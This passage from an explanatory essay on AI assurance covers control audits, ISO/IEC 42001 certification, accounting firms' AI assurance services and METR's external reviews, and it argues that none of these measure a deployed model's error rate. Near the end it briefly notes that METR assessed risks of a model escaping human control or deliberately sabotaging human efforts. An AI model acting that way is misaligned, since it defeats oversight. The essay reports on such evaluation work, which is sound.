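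The auditor gives an opinion on the controls, not on the share of wrong answers. This is true even for processing integrity, which sounds closer to the accuracy limit because it concerns whether processing is complete, valid and accurate. The report still helps someone auditing the agency, because evidence that staff can't secretly edit the log makes a sample from it more trustworthy.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to set policies and objectives, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems and correct problems. A certification body reviews documents, interviews staff and looks for evidence that they follow the procedures. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a check each year.

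Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. The certificate is evidence that Anthropic has an organised way of managing AI risks, but it doesn't show how often Claude gives a wrong answer. The standard leaves performance targets to the organisation, so one certified company could accept an error rate of 1% and another a rate of 10%.

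### Accounting firms' AI assurance services

The large accounting firms now sell assurance for AI as a separate service, such as PwC's Assurance for AI, launched in 2025. The work can include reviewing how a company governs AI, testing controls, and testing a model's outputs. Some of the work is advice to prepare a company for a later audit, which gives outsiders no assurance. A firm that helped design the controls would have trouble giving an independent opinion on them.

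Under ISAE 3000, these firms could give reasonable assurance on an error rate. No well-known public report from these services gives an opinion on a deployed language model's error rate, but private reports may, since clients usually decide whether to publish the results. The fact that firms offer these services is therefore little evidence of what they have delivered.

### Reviews of frontier AI developers

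Independent reviews of frontier developers have tested models more directly, though for different dangers. In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR tested the model on software tasks and estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 17 minutes. From this and other evidence, METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by, for example, greatly speeding up AI research or escaping human control.

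This numerical result measures the model's ability on prepared tasks, not its failures in service. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers about how it had trained the model, which METR couldn't fully check.

In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would deliberately sabotage human efforts. METR assessed Anthropic's evidence and reasoning and agreed that the risk was very low, although it disagreed with parts of the argument. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but it doesn't measure how often a deployed system misbehaves.

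The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could check more of a company's claims themselves, but they would probably still focus on dangerous capabilities and safeguards rather than on how often a particular operator's assistant gives wrong answers.
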